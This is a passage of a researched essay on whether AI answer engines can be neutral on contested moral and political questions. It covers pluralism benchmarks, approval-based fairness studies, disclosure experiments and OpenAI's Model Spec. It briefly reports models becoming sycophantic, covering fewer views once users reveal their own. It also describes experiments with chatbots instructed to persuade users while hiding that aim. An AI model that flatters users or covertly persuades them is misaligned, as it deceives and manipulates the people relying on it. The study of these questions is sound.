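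- Models learn from biased text and from people with biases of their own.
- Because a model picks its words partly at random, it could be neutral on average and still give a biased answer on a particular occasion.

Most of these arguments show that no reply can be neutral in every sense, but they are weaker against neutrality in any one sense. A developer can check whether two paragraphs are equally long and equally careful, even if the decision to write two paragraphs reflects a belief in tolerance. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge the view that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept values like tolerance. They also adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to a single reply, some to a whole system and one to all the systems people use.

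| Level | Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Refusal | Declining to respond | Frustrates users and can withhold information they need |
| Reply | Avoidance | Giving related information without answering | Can confuse users or hint at an answer |
| Reply | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable viewpoints | Someone has to define "reasonable", and replies get long |
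| Reply | Output transparency | Taking a side and labelling the reply as biased | The label doesn't remove the influence |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Treating users and comparable topics alike | Rules out useful personalisation |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own bias | Reinforces what people already think |
| System | System transparency | Documenting the system's biases and their sources | Leaves the biases in place |
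| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Having many engines with different biases | Contradictory answers, and some unsafe engines |

Calling some of these techniques neutral is a stretch. An engine that tells Catholics that abortion is wrong and secular feminists that it isn't would defer equally to every user's opinion, but it would give both groups a one-sided answer. Output transparency makes a bias easier to notice but doesn't reduce it. The techniques are better understood as ways to limit the harm that bias does, and different techniques suit different questions.

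Fisher and colleagues illustrate this with a test of models from 2024 and early 2025. They turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions and judged that models should simply answer them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8 percent of the time and avoided the question 16.7 percent of the time. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6 percent of the time. Presenting a range of reasonable views would suit a question about abortion, but not one about whether anyone may hold slaves.

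### Covering every reasonable answer

Reasonable pluralism depends on knowing which answers are reasonable. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) tries to define this precisely. In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. The paper uses the term for the set of all reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A reply that covers the whole set is called Overton-pluralistic.

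The "or" in that definition combines the epistemic and behavioural criteria for a contested question, which let in different answers. The view that a statue and its clay are two things meets the epistemic criterion because there are good arguments for it, while young-Earth creationism gets in under the behavioural one because many people believe it. Sorensen and colleagues allow for extra restrictions from above, on grounds such as safety, so a company could remove creationism from the window, but it would then be deciding what is reasonable.

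Sorensen and colleagues suggest several ways to find the window of reasonable answers. Researchers could survey a population, group similar answers and keep those with enough support, or they could ask people which answers are reasonable. Experts could also judge, though that would be hard to do for every question. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest that engines state how much support or certainty each answer has, to reduce the risk of false balance. The reply would then be a weighted survey of the answers.

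*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the Overton window models cover. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions about politics, religion, family and other subjects. Each participant answered three questions in their own words and rated how well eight models' replies represented their perspective. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used these votes to group people with similar views. A reply counted as covering a viewpoint if the people who held it rated the reply at least 4 out of 5 on average.

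On gun control, this produced six viewpoints. Suppose a reply satisfies only the 61 percent who want stricter laws and the 5 percent who want some regulation but also affirm gun rights. It scores 0.33 if all viewpoints count equally, because it covers two of the six, and about 0.66 if each viewpoint is weighted by the number of people who hold it. The first score resembles equal treatment and the second resembles due weight. A developer who optimised for the second could ignore small groups with little effect on the score.

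On average the models scored 0.39 on the unweighted measure and 0.48 on the weighted one. Satisfying only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.524 on the weighted measure, which is higher than seven of the eight models scored. This may partly reflect noise, because people who hold the same view don't always agree about whether a reply represents it. Even an engine that combined the best parts of all eight models' replies would miss nearly a third of the viewpoints.

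In an earlier study, models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more politically slanted to people. The correlation was −0.41 across only seven models, so it could easily be chance. The link is plausible, though, because a bland reply can seem impartial while leaving out most people's views.

A high coverage score doesn't guarantee a good survey either. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in a reply that people hold or consider defensible. If people hold six views and an engine lists ten, including five of those six, its coverage is 5 ÷ 6, or 83 percent, but its validity is 5 ÷ 10, or 50 percent. Without the second measure, an engine could improve its score by inventing positions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* also found that models covered fewer views after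 users revealed their own, which the paper attributes to sycophancy.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes asking the people who disagree whether an answer is fair, instead of defining what a neutral text looks like. Among answers to a controversial question that the same percentage of each side would say fairly include their perspective, the engine should give the one with the highest percentage. He calls this maximum equal approval and presents it as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's policy. People can approve of an answer they disagree with, as long as they think it treats their side fairly.

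Suppose an answer engine drafts three replies to "Is abortion wrong?", and researchers show them to people who think abortion is permissible and people who think it is wrong.

| Draft | Approval among those who think it permissible | Approval among those who think it wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: mostly arguments for permissibility | 85% | 45% | 40 points |
| B: the best case for each side | 68% | 68% | 0 |
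| C: a vague reply about a difficult personal choice | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The method has two steps. The first removes any draft if another does better with one group and no worse with the other. This removes draft C, because B does better with both groups. A and B remain because each is the best available for one of the groups. Economists would say they lie on the Pareto frontier. The second step chooses the remaining draft with the smallest gap, which is B.

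The first step prevents the engine from achieving equality by displeasing everyone, and the second prevents it from pleasing one side at the other's expense, even when this would raise average approval. If 95 percent of the first group approved of A, A's average would be 70 percent, higher than B's, but B would still win. The rule can therefore impose a large loss on one group for a small gain to the other. For example, it favors approval rates of 67/67 over 90/66, which lowers one group's approval by 23 points to raise the other's by one. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, the 2026 paper that develops Stray's idea, allows for other rules of balance where strict equality seems wrong.

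The paper justifies the approach by the purpose of neutrality. It draws on the study of mediation, where neutrality helps to keep the trust of both parties. The approach should also encourage good arguments, because people will disapprove of a reply that makes a weak case for their side or a misleading one for the other. Some critics think treating unequal parties equally preserves their inequality. The paper argues in response that equal approval gives small groups more influence than their numbers would, and that people often dispute which side has more power.

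### The test on 20 American controversies

Stray and his colleagues tested the idea on 7,434 Americans. They chose 20 policy issues that divide the public, including abortion, the death penalty, gun control, school vouchers and transgender athletes. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly worded on either side. Five models answered all 200 questions normally. GPT-5.4 also wrote three other replies to each question, one from each side's perspective and one balanced. The balanced reply had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement.

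Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one reply on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers scored the ratings from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval). The last column shows how often each kind of reply came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, normal | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 issues |
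| Gemini 3 Flash, normal | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 issues |
| GPT-5.4, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 issues |
| Grok 4.1, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 | none |
| Llama 4 Maverick, normal | 0.59 | 0.70 | none |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | none |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | none |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 issues |

Grok's normal replies resemble draft C. The two sides approved of them nearly equally, but less than they approved of the balanced replies. People rated the balanced replies only about 0.06 lower than replies that took their own side, and the difference almost disappeared when the statement to rate was "This AI response is fair". On every issue, at least one reply scored above 0.60 with both sides.

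On this scale, 0.75 corresponds to "agree", so a score of 0.68 means that the average rating was a little short of agreement, not that 68% of participants approved. GPT-5.4 wrote all the balanced replies, so other models might do better or worse. Participants also never chose between a balanced reply and one that agreed with them, and people who call a balanced reply fair may still prefer to use the one that agrees.

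On abortion, one of the hardest issues, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced reply than for the one that took their side. The researchers attribute such large drops to people objecting to the other side being included at all. Someone who thinks that abortion kills a child may see an even-handed survey of the issue much as others would see an even-handed survey on killing toddlers. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". People like this see equal treatment as a bias, so no balanced wording will satisfy them.

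The participants said whether abortion should be legal, which is a different question from whether it is wrong. Many people think it is wrong but should be legal, and they might want a reply to the moral question that neither side in the study would write.

### Where approval is a poor guide

When a question has more than two sides, someone has to decide how many to include. Positions on abortion, for example, range from never permissible to always permissible, with several in between. The 2026 paper suggests a method from the theory of fair representation. If a reply has room for five positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least a fifth of the population would be guaranteed representation. A position held by 10 percent could be left out, however good its arguments, because the method represents people rather than ideas. An original argument by a single philosopher would be left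 out until enough people accepted it.

Including a fringe side causes more trouble. Suppose someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, and researchers survey people who think they do and people who think they don't. A plain "no" might get approval from 5 percent of the first group and 95 percent of the second, while "scientists disagree" might get 40 percent from each. Both drafts pass the first step, and the second step picks "scientists disagree", which is false.

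Stray and his colleagues limited their study to questions of value, and they suspect that most factual disputes are about sources and how to interpret the facts. They expect the method to favour the truth too, since people object to misleading arguments, but they leave testing this to future research. In the vaccine example, the misleading reply wins even though the people who know it is misleading object to it. An engine would need to identify settled questions before it asked for anyone's approval, so the method can't replace a criterion for deciding which questions are contested.

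The method also includes only people who can answer a survey, which matters a good deal in moral disputes about whose interests count. People who oppose abortion think it wrongs a being that can't take part, and critics of meat-eating think the same about animals. A survey of human adults doesn't settle either question, and measuring their approval gives no say to those whose interests are in dispute.

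Metaphysical questions often lack sides. Most people have no opinion about whether a statue and its clay are one thing, so they could judge only whether a reply was clear and pleasant to read. The incentive to give good arguments would disappear, because it depends on people who know their own side's case well enough to notice when a reply weakens it. Philosophers could judge the replies instead. For free will, an engine's developers might recruit compatibilists, libertarians and people who deny that we have free will, and look for a reply that similar shares of all three groups call fair. A conditional answer might do well, since all three can agree on what follows from each definition of free will.

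People with firm views about God don't form two camps. Christians and Muslims side together against atheists on whether God exists, but disagree with each other on whether God is a Trinity. Hindus and Buddhists might object that asking whether God exists already assumes a particular idea of God. A reply that half of believers and half of atheists called fair might still omit every non-Western tradition, and few respondents to a survey in Texas would notice. Maximum equal approval works best for disputes that resemble American elections, with two well-informed sides of roughly known size. It is still a useful check elsewhere, because a reply that one group overwhelmingly calls unfair probably deserves another look.

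### Four roles for an engine

Another approach is to ask what job an engine is doing. In medical ethics, an influential paper compared doctors who simply inform patients with doctors who try to persuade them or decide for them. Coghlan, Chia and colleagues (2025), in *Control Search Rankings, Control the World*, do the same for search engines and describe four roles, from the least intervention to the most:

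- A customer servant returns exactly what the user asked for. Asked why abortion is wrong, it would find pages that say so.
- A librarian works out what the user is really looking for, perhaps from earlier searches, and provides it without judging it. A theology student might get papal documents and a medical student clinical guidelines.
- A journalist also tries to give the user a basic, balanced understanding, including facts and arguments that the user didn't request.
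- A teacher guides the user towards what the system treats as correct, and demotes or hides material that it treats as false, harmful or superficial.

Coghlan and colleagues think ordinary search engines mostly act as librarians. In 2017 Microsoft's Bing acted as a journalist for some sensitive queries, such as whether hot yoga is good for you, by showing more than one perspective. Coghlan and colleagues place engines built on language models closest to the teacher, because these engines give direct answers and leave out much of the available information.

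That seems right for bare verdicts, but a composed survey of the abortion debate is closer to journalism. Real teachers are also often nondirective, keeping their conclusions to themselves, so the scheme's teacher represents only one way to teach. Coghlan and colleagues accept that different occasions may justify different roles. An engine could act as a teacher about vaccines, a journalist about abortion and a librarian for someone who wants to read Aquinas. This is more flexible than a single standard of neutrality, but the engine still has to recognise which kind of question it has received.

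### Engines with a declared commitment

An engine could also give up on neutrality and answer from one tradition. A Catholic engine could say that abortion is wrong and explain the Church's reasons, and a utilitarian one could reach a different conclusion. Each would have a narrower scope in Sanger's sense, like the encyclopedia of American politics. Users could allow for its outlook, as readers of a Catholic weekly do. If there were enough such engines, people could compare them, which is what Fisher and colleagues mean by neutrality through diversity. The 2026 paper on equal approval notes that mediators with open ties to one side sometimes succeed, and suggests that an openly committed AI system might also win broad trust.

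The religious-freedom researcher Dennis Petri turned down an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot. In Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, he argues that an outlook a company can install with a system prompt is only a costume. He compares the conservative chatbot with one from the faith-technology company Gloo, which adjusts its spiritual answers to what the user already believes. Petri regards them as the same product, a machine that confirms people's opinions when they need help finding out where they are wrong.

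A chatbot that adapts to each user can agree with everyone, but a Catholic engine would give the same answer to a Catholic who doubts the Church's teaching and to an atheist who wants to understand it. It could tell a Catholic that she has misunderstood her own tradition, which a chatbot that adapts to her views could not do. Petri's worry still applies if people consult only the engine that shares their outlook, as many probably would.

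A declared commitment also doesn't remove the need to handle disagreement fairly. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model towards a group's perspective can reduce the group to a stereotype. Jewish authorities, for example, disagree about when abortion is permissible. A Jewish engine that gave one answer would be siding with some of them, and if it surveyed their views, it would have to decide whose to include and how much space to give Orthodox and Reform rulings.

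## What should an engine disclose about its answer?

People who use an engine meant for everyone know little about what shaped its answer unless the company discloses it, whereas people who choose a Catholic engine know its outlook before they ask about abortion. The table lists six things a company could disclose, with invented examples for the question of whether euthanasia is wrong.

| Disclosure | Example | What the user could do with it |
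|---|---|---|
| That the question is contested | "Well-informed people disagree about this." | Look for the other side's arguments before deciding |
| How much support each view has, and among whom | "Most of the public would allow it, but most doctors who care for the dying would not." | Ask why the groups differ, and whose view should count |
| The sources | Links to a bishop's letter and a philosopher's article | Check the summary, and see who is missing |
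| The engine's own leaning | "In tests, this engine's replies tended to favour allowing it." | Allow for the slant or get a second opinion |
| The instructions behind the reply | "The company tells the model not to recommend a position." | See that the engine's silence is a policy and not a judgment about the arguments |
| Who wrote the instructions and who pays | "A hospice charity funds this service and wrote its instructions." | Judge whether someone has a stake in the answer |

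A user can check the sources elsewhere, along with how contested the question is and what support each position has, because these are facts about the debate. But she mostly has to trust the company about the engine's leaning, instructions and funding.

### Should teachers say what they think?

Teachers have long faced a similar choice about their own opinions. Kelly (1986), in *Discussing Controversial Issues*, distinguished four positions:

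- **Exclusive neutrality:** the teacher keeps controversial issues out of the classroom.
- **Exclusive partiality:** the teacher tries to win students over to one view.
- **Neutral impartiality:** the teacher leads a fair discussion and keeps her own view to herself.
- **Committed impartiality:** the teacher leads a fair discussion and also says what she thinks.

For an engine, these four positions correspond roughly to a refusal, a one-sided verdict, a survey answer, and a survey answer with a verdict added. Kelly defended committed impartiality. The Canadian education network EdCan explains that he separates neutrality, a personal stance, from impartiality, a way of teaching. A teacher can be scrupulously fair while stating her opinions, and keeping them private doesn't prevent her from steering a class through her choice of materials.

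*Making a Case for Teacher Political Disclosure* (Journell, 2016) describes American teachers steering students without stating their own views. During the 2008 presidential election, Journell observed four teachers who refused to say whom they supported, and all four gave signs of it. One regularly showed Barack Obama's speeches without a Republican reply. In 2012, Journell asked 26 students to say how another teacher who wouldn't disclose his vote had voted. The teacher had voted for Obama. Eleven students answered correctly and could point to things he had said, eight guessed correctly without such evidence, four thought he had voted for the Republican, and three had no idea. Journell argues that students who can't detect a teacher's leaning may mistake his opinions for facts.

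Two other teachers told their classes in 2008 whom they supported. One tried to give students' opinions equal weight, while the other called Republicans "evil". Journell found no shift towards the teacher's politics in either class, and one conservative student said the outspoken teacher had made him more of a Republican. Two classes are very little evidence, but a larger study had a similar result. The student newspaper article *Freedom of teach* reports that Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy studied 1,001 students in 21 high schools in the American Midwest, and that most did not change their beliefs after hearing their teachers' views. A sizeable minority may still have changed theirs.

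Hess and McAvoy think teachers should disclose their views in some cases but not others, which McAvoy treats as a matter of professional judgment. In *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?*, McAvoy (2017) distinguishes sharing a view as one among many from advocating it. In Hess and McAvoy's study, 79 percent of 518 students thought it was fine for social studies teachers to share opinions, but those who approved of sharing objected to preaching. In one of McAvoy's examples, a class has spent two weeks on gun laws when a student asks Mr. Ford what he thinks. He could decline, because his answer might turn a discussion among students into an argument with him. Or he could give his view along with a doubt he has about it, which might revive the discussion and is unlikely to overwhelm students who have heard two weeks of competing arguments.

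*Social Studies Teachers’ Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion* reports interviews with twelve teachers in a rural American county. They generally rejected Kelly's proposal and preferred to act as impartial facilitators.

No disclosure policy would cover what Hess and McAvoy call "political seepage". McAvoy gives the example of an economics teacher who says that all the indicators show the economy has improved under Obama and that anyone who disagrees doesn't know what they are talking about. The teacher probably believes she has stated a fact. An engine that writes "unborn child" or "fetus" without comment can bias a reply in the same way, and a notice about its opinions wouldn't cover its choice of words.

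Journell's main argument applies to engines, but much of the rest does not. Mr. Ford knows his students have already heard the competing arguments, but an engine can't assume its users have. Students also hear from other teachers. McAvoy points out that one teacher's campaign button is one message among many, but if every teacher wore the same button, the school would seem to have taken a side. A few engines that all announced the same leaning would be more like that school. A reputation for impartiality could also give an engine's opinion more weight than a teacher's.

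### Does a model have a view to disclose?

A teacher who says what she thinks about free will is reporting an opinion she will probably still hold next week. It is less clear that a language model's answer reflects anything that stable.

Models answer these questions with some consistency. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) put 42 questions about reality, human nature and values to eight models, ten times each. Two answers from the same model to the same question differed 13 percent of the time on average, compared with 22 percent for answers from two different models. Claude Opus 5's answers differed least often, at 5 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's most often, at 21 percent.

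But instructions changed the models' answers. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care made them more likely to say that all behaviour is determined, rather than that free will is real for at least some behaviour. Telling them "You are a philosopher" moved them towards the view that reality has a spiritual dimension. So the same model might report one metaphysical view in a meditation app and another in a homework app. The free will question also allowed only one choice, although many compatibilists would accept both options, so even a perfectly stable answer would be a poor summary of a view.

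Answers also change with the user's vocabulary and politics. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of political questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, switched sides in 16.9 percent of pairs, and the three closed models did so in 4.2 percent. When the researchers described the user as liberal or conservative, every model they could analyse moved towards that side. The gap between the answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale.

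Some of this variation is excusable, because loaded terms carry different assumptions and people react to them too. Neutral rewording seems to change the answers less. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models' answers to original and paraphrased political statements had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. But if an adviser's opinion depends on the listener's politics, disclosing that opinion tells her little she didn't already know.

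The language of the question can also affect the answer. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) had models vote on 48 Swiss referendums, using the official texts in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 answered consistently across the languages 98 percent of the time, but Mistral's model only 50 percent. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also found that models can judge the same moral scenario differently in different languages.

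Barmettler's study also shows that a model's leaning is hard to summarise in a phrase. On a questionnaire about policy, the models agreed most with left-wing parties. On the referendums, most of them agreed more with centrist parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. That comparison included only eight models, and they could only vote yes or no. Still, the label "leans left" could fit an engine's answers to general questions and mislead users about its answers to specific ones.

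A company can't solve this by having the model describe itself. As with consciousness, post-training can teach a model to reply "I have no opinion on abortion" whether or not its other replies favour a side. One conversation also may not be typical. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that separate runs of a model tend to share beliefs but can diverge, depending on the context and the reasoning the model happens to generate. Several philosophers interviewed for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) had already noticed the practical result. They said they could easily talk models into contradicting themselves, and that the replies had no "weight".

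It would be better for the company to measure the model's leaning from its replies. It could ask the model a question a thousand times, in several languages and wordings and on behalf of users with different politics, and publish the spread. Suppose the model favours compatibilism in 70 percent of replies overall, but between 40 and 90 percent depending on the wording. Those figures would be more informative than "I lean towards compatibilism". If the spread were wide enough, it would be accurate to disclose that the model has no settled view.

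### Does disclosure work?

The best-known research on disclosure is discouraging. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers were paid more for higher guesses. When they disclosed this, they gave even more biased advice, and the guessers did not discount it enough. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two possible reasons for the added bias. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or feel that a warning has freed them from the duty to be fair.

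Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments often made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. A language model presumably doesn't feel that a warning has cleared its conscience, but the people who train it might, and a company that puts "may be biased" under every reply could put less effort into removing the bias.

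Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy. They told some participants that an AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points out of 100 on average, and the label made no significant difference, although nearly all the participants who saw the AI label believed it.

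In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them to support a policy without revealing that aim. One group got no disclosure, a second saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim. The label alone didn't reduce the chatbot's persuasive effect, probably because at least 98 percent of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI anyway. Also showing the instructions cut the effect by half.

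A general warning about AI persuasion can work about as well as a more specific one. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Also saying which way this particular model would argue made no significant difference, and the warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general.

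The study by DiGiuseppe and Robison reveals a drawback. They had ChatGPT talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some Democrats and some Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards the other party's sources, so the two groups got opposite warnings about the same model.

| Experiment | What people learned beforehand | Effect on persuasion |
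|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | No significant change |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | They were talking to an AI | 13.1 points, against 12.6 without the label |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |
| Orchinik and Rand | Models can have instructions to persuade | Down 46 percent |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT is biased against your party | Down 23 percent, or 28 percent with a stronger message |

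In the last experiment, the warning made people less likely to give up mistaken beliefs. Without it, 34.4 percent of participants completely gave up their initial belief, compared with 22.1 percent of those who saw the stronger version. A good disclosure would make users more discerning, not just harder to persuade. None of these studies tested for this. Researchers could do so by giving people a sound argument or a misleading one, with or without a notice, and checking whether the notice makes only the misleading one less persuasive.

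Noticing a model's bias may not be enough to resist it either. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people who recognised that a model was biased were influenced no less than others. The warnings that worked came before the conversation. That timing might explain the difference, though the studies differ in many other ways.

All the models in the table had also been instructed to persuade or had written messages for that purpose. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, models without such instructions hardly moved opinion, so a warning would have had almost nothing to prevent. Disclosing a model's instructions matters most when they tell it to take a side.

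### Which disclosures are worth making

None of these experiments tested disclosing that a question is contested, how much support each view has, or which sources the answer uses, but there are good arguments for disclosing all three. They are part of an accurate answer, they tell users that there are other views to consider, and outsiders can catch a company that gets them wrong. If the engine gives figures for support, a user may treat the most popular view as the engine's verdict, so the engine should add that the count doesn't settle the question.

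Disclosing the engine's instructions has the best experimental support. The company's own software should display them, because a model might misreport them, and an outside auditor should be able to confirm that they are real. Most users won't read a long system prompt, so each reply could include a one-sentence summary of the part that shaped that reply.

It makes sense to name a funder that has a stake in the answer, as the hospice charity does. But the jar-of-coins experiment suggests that users won't discount the advice enough, so disclosure is no substitute for keeping the funder away from the engine's instructions. The company could publish its measurements of the engine's leaning on a separate page, for interested users and for researchers who want to check them.

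Some disclosures look responsible but do little else. An "AI-generated" label gives users of an answer engine no new information and does not protect them from influence, though EU law now requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The statement "As an AI, I have no opinions" is worse, because it encourages users to trust replies that may well favor one side. A permanent warning that AI can be biased is harder to judge. A similar warning worked when people read it once, but users may stop noticing a permanent one, and until they do, it casts as much doubt on good answers as on bad ones.

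### A reply about free will

Here is how an engine could make the better-supported disclosures when someone asks, "Do we have free will?"

> Philosophers disagree about this, partly because they disagree about what free will is. Suppose the past and the laws of nature fix everything you do. If free will means that you could have done something else with the same past and laws, you don't have it. If it means acting on your own reasons, without anyone forcing you, you can still have it. Compatibilists think that the kind of free will that matters can exist even if everything is determined. Libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics) think that it can't, but that some of our choices are not determined, so we are free. Others think nobody has free will, and some of them add that undetermined choices wouldn't help, because a choice that happens by chance isn't under your control either. In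 a 2020 survey of 1,785 academic philosophers, more than half of them in the United States, 59 percent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 percent towards libertarianism and 11 percent towards the view that we have no free will (David Bourget and David Chalmers, *Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). That is the opinion of one profession and doesn't prove any of these views right. *Added by the company:* Our instructions tell the model to explain the main positions on questions like this one and not to recommend any of them. You can read the full instructions here.

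The reply doesn't name the engine's funders, on the assumption that none has an obvious stake in whether people have free will. A foundation that campaigns against harsh prison sentences might have one, since some philosophers argue that nobody deserves punishment if nobody is free. An engine funded by such a foundation should disclose that funding.

If the user then asks what the engine itself thinks, it should not reply "I don't have a view" unless tests support that claim. It could give the company's figures for how often the model favours each position and how much that depends on the wording. She would then know which position its replies tend to favour, and that this tendency is not a further argument for compatibilism.

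## What rules have companies and governments set?

The imaginary company in the free will example told its model to explain the main positions and recommend none of them. Several real companies have published instructions of this kind. The two most detailed are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and each company uses its document in training. The United States has rules for the models its agencies buy, China regulates what engines may tell the public, and the European Union mainly regulates manipulation and disclosure.

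### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times, most recently on October 29, 2026. In the original, OpenAI (2024) wrote that firm rules were unsuitable for deciding how a model should approach controversial topics, and set defaults instead. In one example, the model told a user who insisted that the Earth is flat that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an essay about that version, complained of "bothsidesism", or false balance.

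The later versions are firmer. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of the February 2025 version, says the model must not steer users in pursuit of an agenda. Steering includes leaving out viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics, so OpenAI doesn't regard refusal as neutral.

OpenAI's main rules for contested questions are in a section of its Model Spec called "Assume an objective point of view". In the 2025 version, the model should describe the significant views fairly and give the strongest arguments for each. It should give more attention to views that are more widely accepted and better supported by evidence, much like Wikipedia's due weight policy. On moral questions, it should generally provide context, such as the law and social norms, and outline reasonable arguments without taking a stance. But it should not imply that all positions are equally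 valid, and in clear cases, such as slavery and human trafficking, it should say plainly that the practice is wrong.

This leaves unclear which questions belong to the few. OpenAI mentioned violations of fundamental human rights, which makes its test resemble the political criterion for contested questions. The test is easier to apply to slavery than to the death penalty, which many human rights organisations regard as a violation of the right to life and many governments still use.

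OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganises the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Approaching questions objectively is still one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one.

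The rule about inferring preferences matters because engines now store information about their users. Suppose a woman has told ChatGPT that she is Catholic and later asks whether euthanasia is wrong. Under the rule, she should get the same range of views as anyone else unless she asks for the Catholic one. But under the new version, the model should also use past conversations and memories to work out what people want. It may be hard to train a model to use this information without guessing which answer would please her.

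OpenAI's rules are less clear about requests for the model's own opinion. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) writes that under the new version the model can take a side when asked. That clearly covers a request such as "argue that euthanasia is wrong". A user who types "what do you think?" has asked for a verdict without specifying a perspective, so the default of objectivity presumably still applies.

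### Who can change OpenAI's defaults

OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override the rules at the highest level, which are mostly prohibitions on serious harm. The lower levels include two kinds of default. Only an explicit instruction from a user or developer can override a user-level default, while context can also override a guideline. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the objective point of view as a user-level default in the February 2025 version, and the principle that no topic is off limits as a guideline. A developer's cooking app could therefore avoid the ethics of abortion without an explicit ban on the subject, but it would need an explicit instruction to argue for one side.

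Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that developers can give a model a specialised role but can't present it as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, and that OpenAI may cut off those who break its policies. Otherwise OpenAI gives developers a lot of freedom, because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. That is reasonable if users notice the restriction, but a missing argument about euthanasia is much harder to notice than a refusal to discuss it.

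OpenAI holds itself to a stricter standard in its own consumer products. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) pledges that OpenAI will never use system messages, its own standing instructions to the model, to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. The 2025 Spec says that personalisation and localisation in these products should not override anything above the level of a guideline, except to comply with the law. So a government could still change ChatGPT's answers about religion or abortion by passing a law, though OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes of this kind.

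The pledge is valuable because a system message is the easiest way to change an engine's answers quickly. But it covers only deliberate interference through those messages, so a bias introduced in post-training would violate the Spec's aims without breaking the pledge. Users also can't inspect the messages to confirm that OpenAI has kept the pledge. OpenAI has published tests of how well its models follow the Spec, and admits that the models don't yet follow it fully.

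### OpenAI's reasons, and its critics

In the March 2026 article, OpenAI explains that it doesn't want to adjudicate morality broadly, because in many cases people don't agree on a single morally correct answer. This reason relies on the behavioural criterion, since it concerns whether people agree, and it leaves open whether a correct answer exists. OpenAI makes an exception for clear wrongs, so slavery doesn't count as an open question, but only because the people who wrote the exception already agree that slavery is wrong.

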